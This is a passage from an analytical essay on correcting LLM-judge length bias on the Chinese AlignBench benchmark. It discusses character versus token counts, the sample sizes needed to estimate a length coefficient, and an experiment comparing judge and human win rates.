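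When both answers in that study were right or both were wrong, judges were still more likely to prefer an answer that repeated things after its final answer. This preference evidently did not favour weak models enough to change the ranking. However, Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, so models closer than that could still change places.

### Characters or tokens

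Wen and colleagues count characters, while Hou and colleagues count tokens. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing developers because each model family splits text differently, so the same Chinese paragraph can have quite different token counts. Counting every answer with one fixed tokenizer would solve this, though it would tie the scores to that tokenizer.

Character counts are easier for others to reproduce, but they exaggerate the length of anything that isn't Chinese. "Transformer" has 11 characters, as many as a short Chinese sentence. The result of the integral has 7 characters when written as 1/(n+1) and 13 as \frac{1}{n+1}, the LaTeX code that a chat app displays as a fraction. A reasonable rule is to count each Chinese character, English word and number as one, and to leave out Markdown symbols and hidden reasoning.

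The unit of length matters less when the measure is relative. If one counting method gives every answer 1.5 times as many units as another, r stays the same. The choice of unit affects the result only when models differ in how much English, code or mathematics they write, which is another reason to leave mathematics scores uncorrected. Anyone publishing corrected scores could calculate them with two counting methods and see whether any ranks change.

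### Are 683 prompts enough?

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model from 805 prompts. AlignBench has fewer, and they cover very different tasks. To calculate how precisely AlignBench could estimate c, we assume that marks vary by 1.4 points around the regression's prediction and that r has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 1.4 points matches the earlier assumption of 2 points for the difference between two models.

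| Data used to estimate c | Answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One model, open-ended questions only | 38 | ±2.2 |
| One model, all prompts | 683 | ±0.5 |
| 17 models, open-ended questions only | 646 | ±0.5 |
| 17 models, writing, role play and open-ended questions | 3,893 | ±0.2 |

If the true value is around 1.5, a separate estimate for each model and category is useless. Pooling all 17 models in the first AlignBench ranking works much better, but it assumes that length helps every model's answers equally. Pooling also makes cheating harder, because one developer's truncated answers would hardly change a coefficient estimated from all the models' answers. Cutting an answer to a single character would still earn a bonus of up to 1.5 points, but the bonus would be added to a score that should be only 1 or 2.

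A shared coefficient for writing and role play might hide a difference between them. The researchers could estimate a coefficient for each and keep them separate only if they clearly differ. The same data would also support terms for headings, lists and bold text, which the FlagEval results suggest are worth including.

A length coefficient c fitted mainly on weaker models would also subtract too much from the strongest models' scores. AlignBench marks stop at 10, and recent models average close to 9. An answer that would have earned a 10 anyway can't gain from being longer. An ordinal regression, which treats the marks as ordered steps, would handle this better than a straight line. Refitting c on recent models only would also help, but it would leave fewer answers to fit it on.

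### When length is merit

Critics of length control argue that long answers often win because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues make this case with an experiment in which they told GPT-4 to write concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that were detailed, relevant and logical (the "quality" prompt below). People and a GPT-4 judge each compared these sets with ordinary GPT-4 answers.

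| Instruction | People's win rate | Judge's win rate | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The judge's uncorrected win rate was within about 5 points of the human win rate every time, while the length-controlled win rate was up to 24 points off. The uncorrected and human win rates both rose by about 50 points between the concise and the detailed answers, so the judge did not react more strongly to length than people did. It also didn't reward length by itself. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times, the tripled answer lost to the single copy more often than it won.

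The length-corrected figure estimates how people would vote if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, but comparing the corrected figure with votes on answers of unequal length makes it look worse than it is.

It is fairer to compare the length-controlled win rate with people's votes on answers from the same length range, which were 29.6% for the concise answers, 56.0% for the detailed ones and 58.9% for the quality prompt. It differs from them by 6, 2 and 10 points. That is better, but the 10-point gap on the quality prompt is still a failure. The prompt made GPT-4's answers both longer and better, and the regression seems to have treated the whole improvement as an effect of length. When the judge compared answers from the same length range, its results were within about a point of people's votes in all three cases.

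Matching answers by length also has flaws. A range of 0–200 words still allows a 40-word answer to be compared with a 180-word one, and an answer that GPT-4 wrote to fill a word count may be worse than one it wrote freely. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to worry that a length correction on AlignBench could erase real progress when a new model writes longer answers because it knows more.

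A benchmark could publish both uncorrected and length-corrected scores. The uncorrected score is the better guide for someone choosing a chatbot, who will read its answers at the length it writes them. The corrected score is more useful to a developer deciding whether a round of training improved the content or only made the answers longer.

### Checking the correction against Chinese readers

Researchers could use human readers' marks to decide how much of c to remove. They would collect marks for the same AlignBench answers, convert them to the judge's scale, and fit the same regression. If c is 1.5 for the judge and 0.9 for readers, the judge's excess is 0.6. Subtracting only 0.6 × r would keep the credit that readers give to longer answers, whether for content or for padding. Subtracting the full 1.5 × r would make sense only if further tests showed that the readers' 0.9 was also a response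 to padding.

The 3,200 human-rated answers behind AlignBench would do for a first attempt, although the models are old.

The corrected scores should then predict votes not used in the fitting. Comparing whole rankings would be a weak test, because the uncorrected scores already do almost perfectly on it. Individual votes between closely matched models are more informative. If the correction changes the predicted winner in a tenth of these comparisons, 1,000 votes would include about 100 where the two scores disagree. That is enough to tell whether the corrected score is right 60% of the time in those cases or only half the time.

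FlagEval-Arena's developers planned in 2025 to release some of its votes. Those votes could be used for information requests, but role play would need votes from another source.
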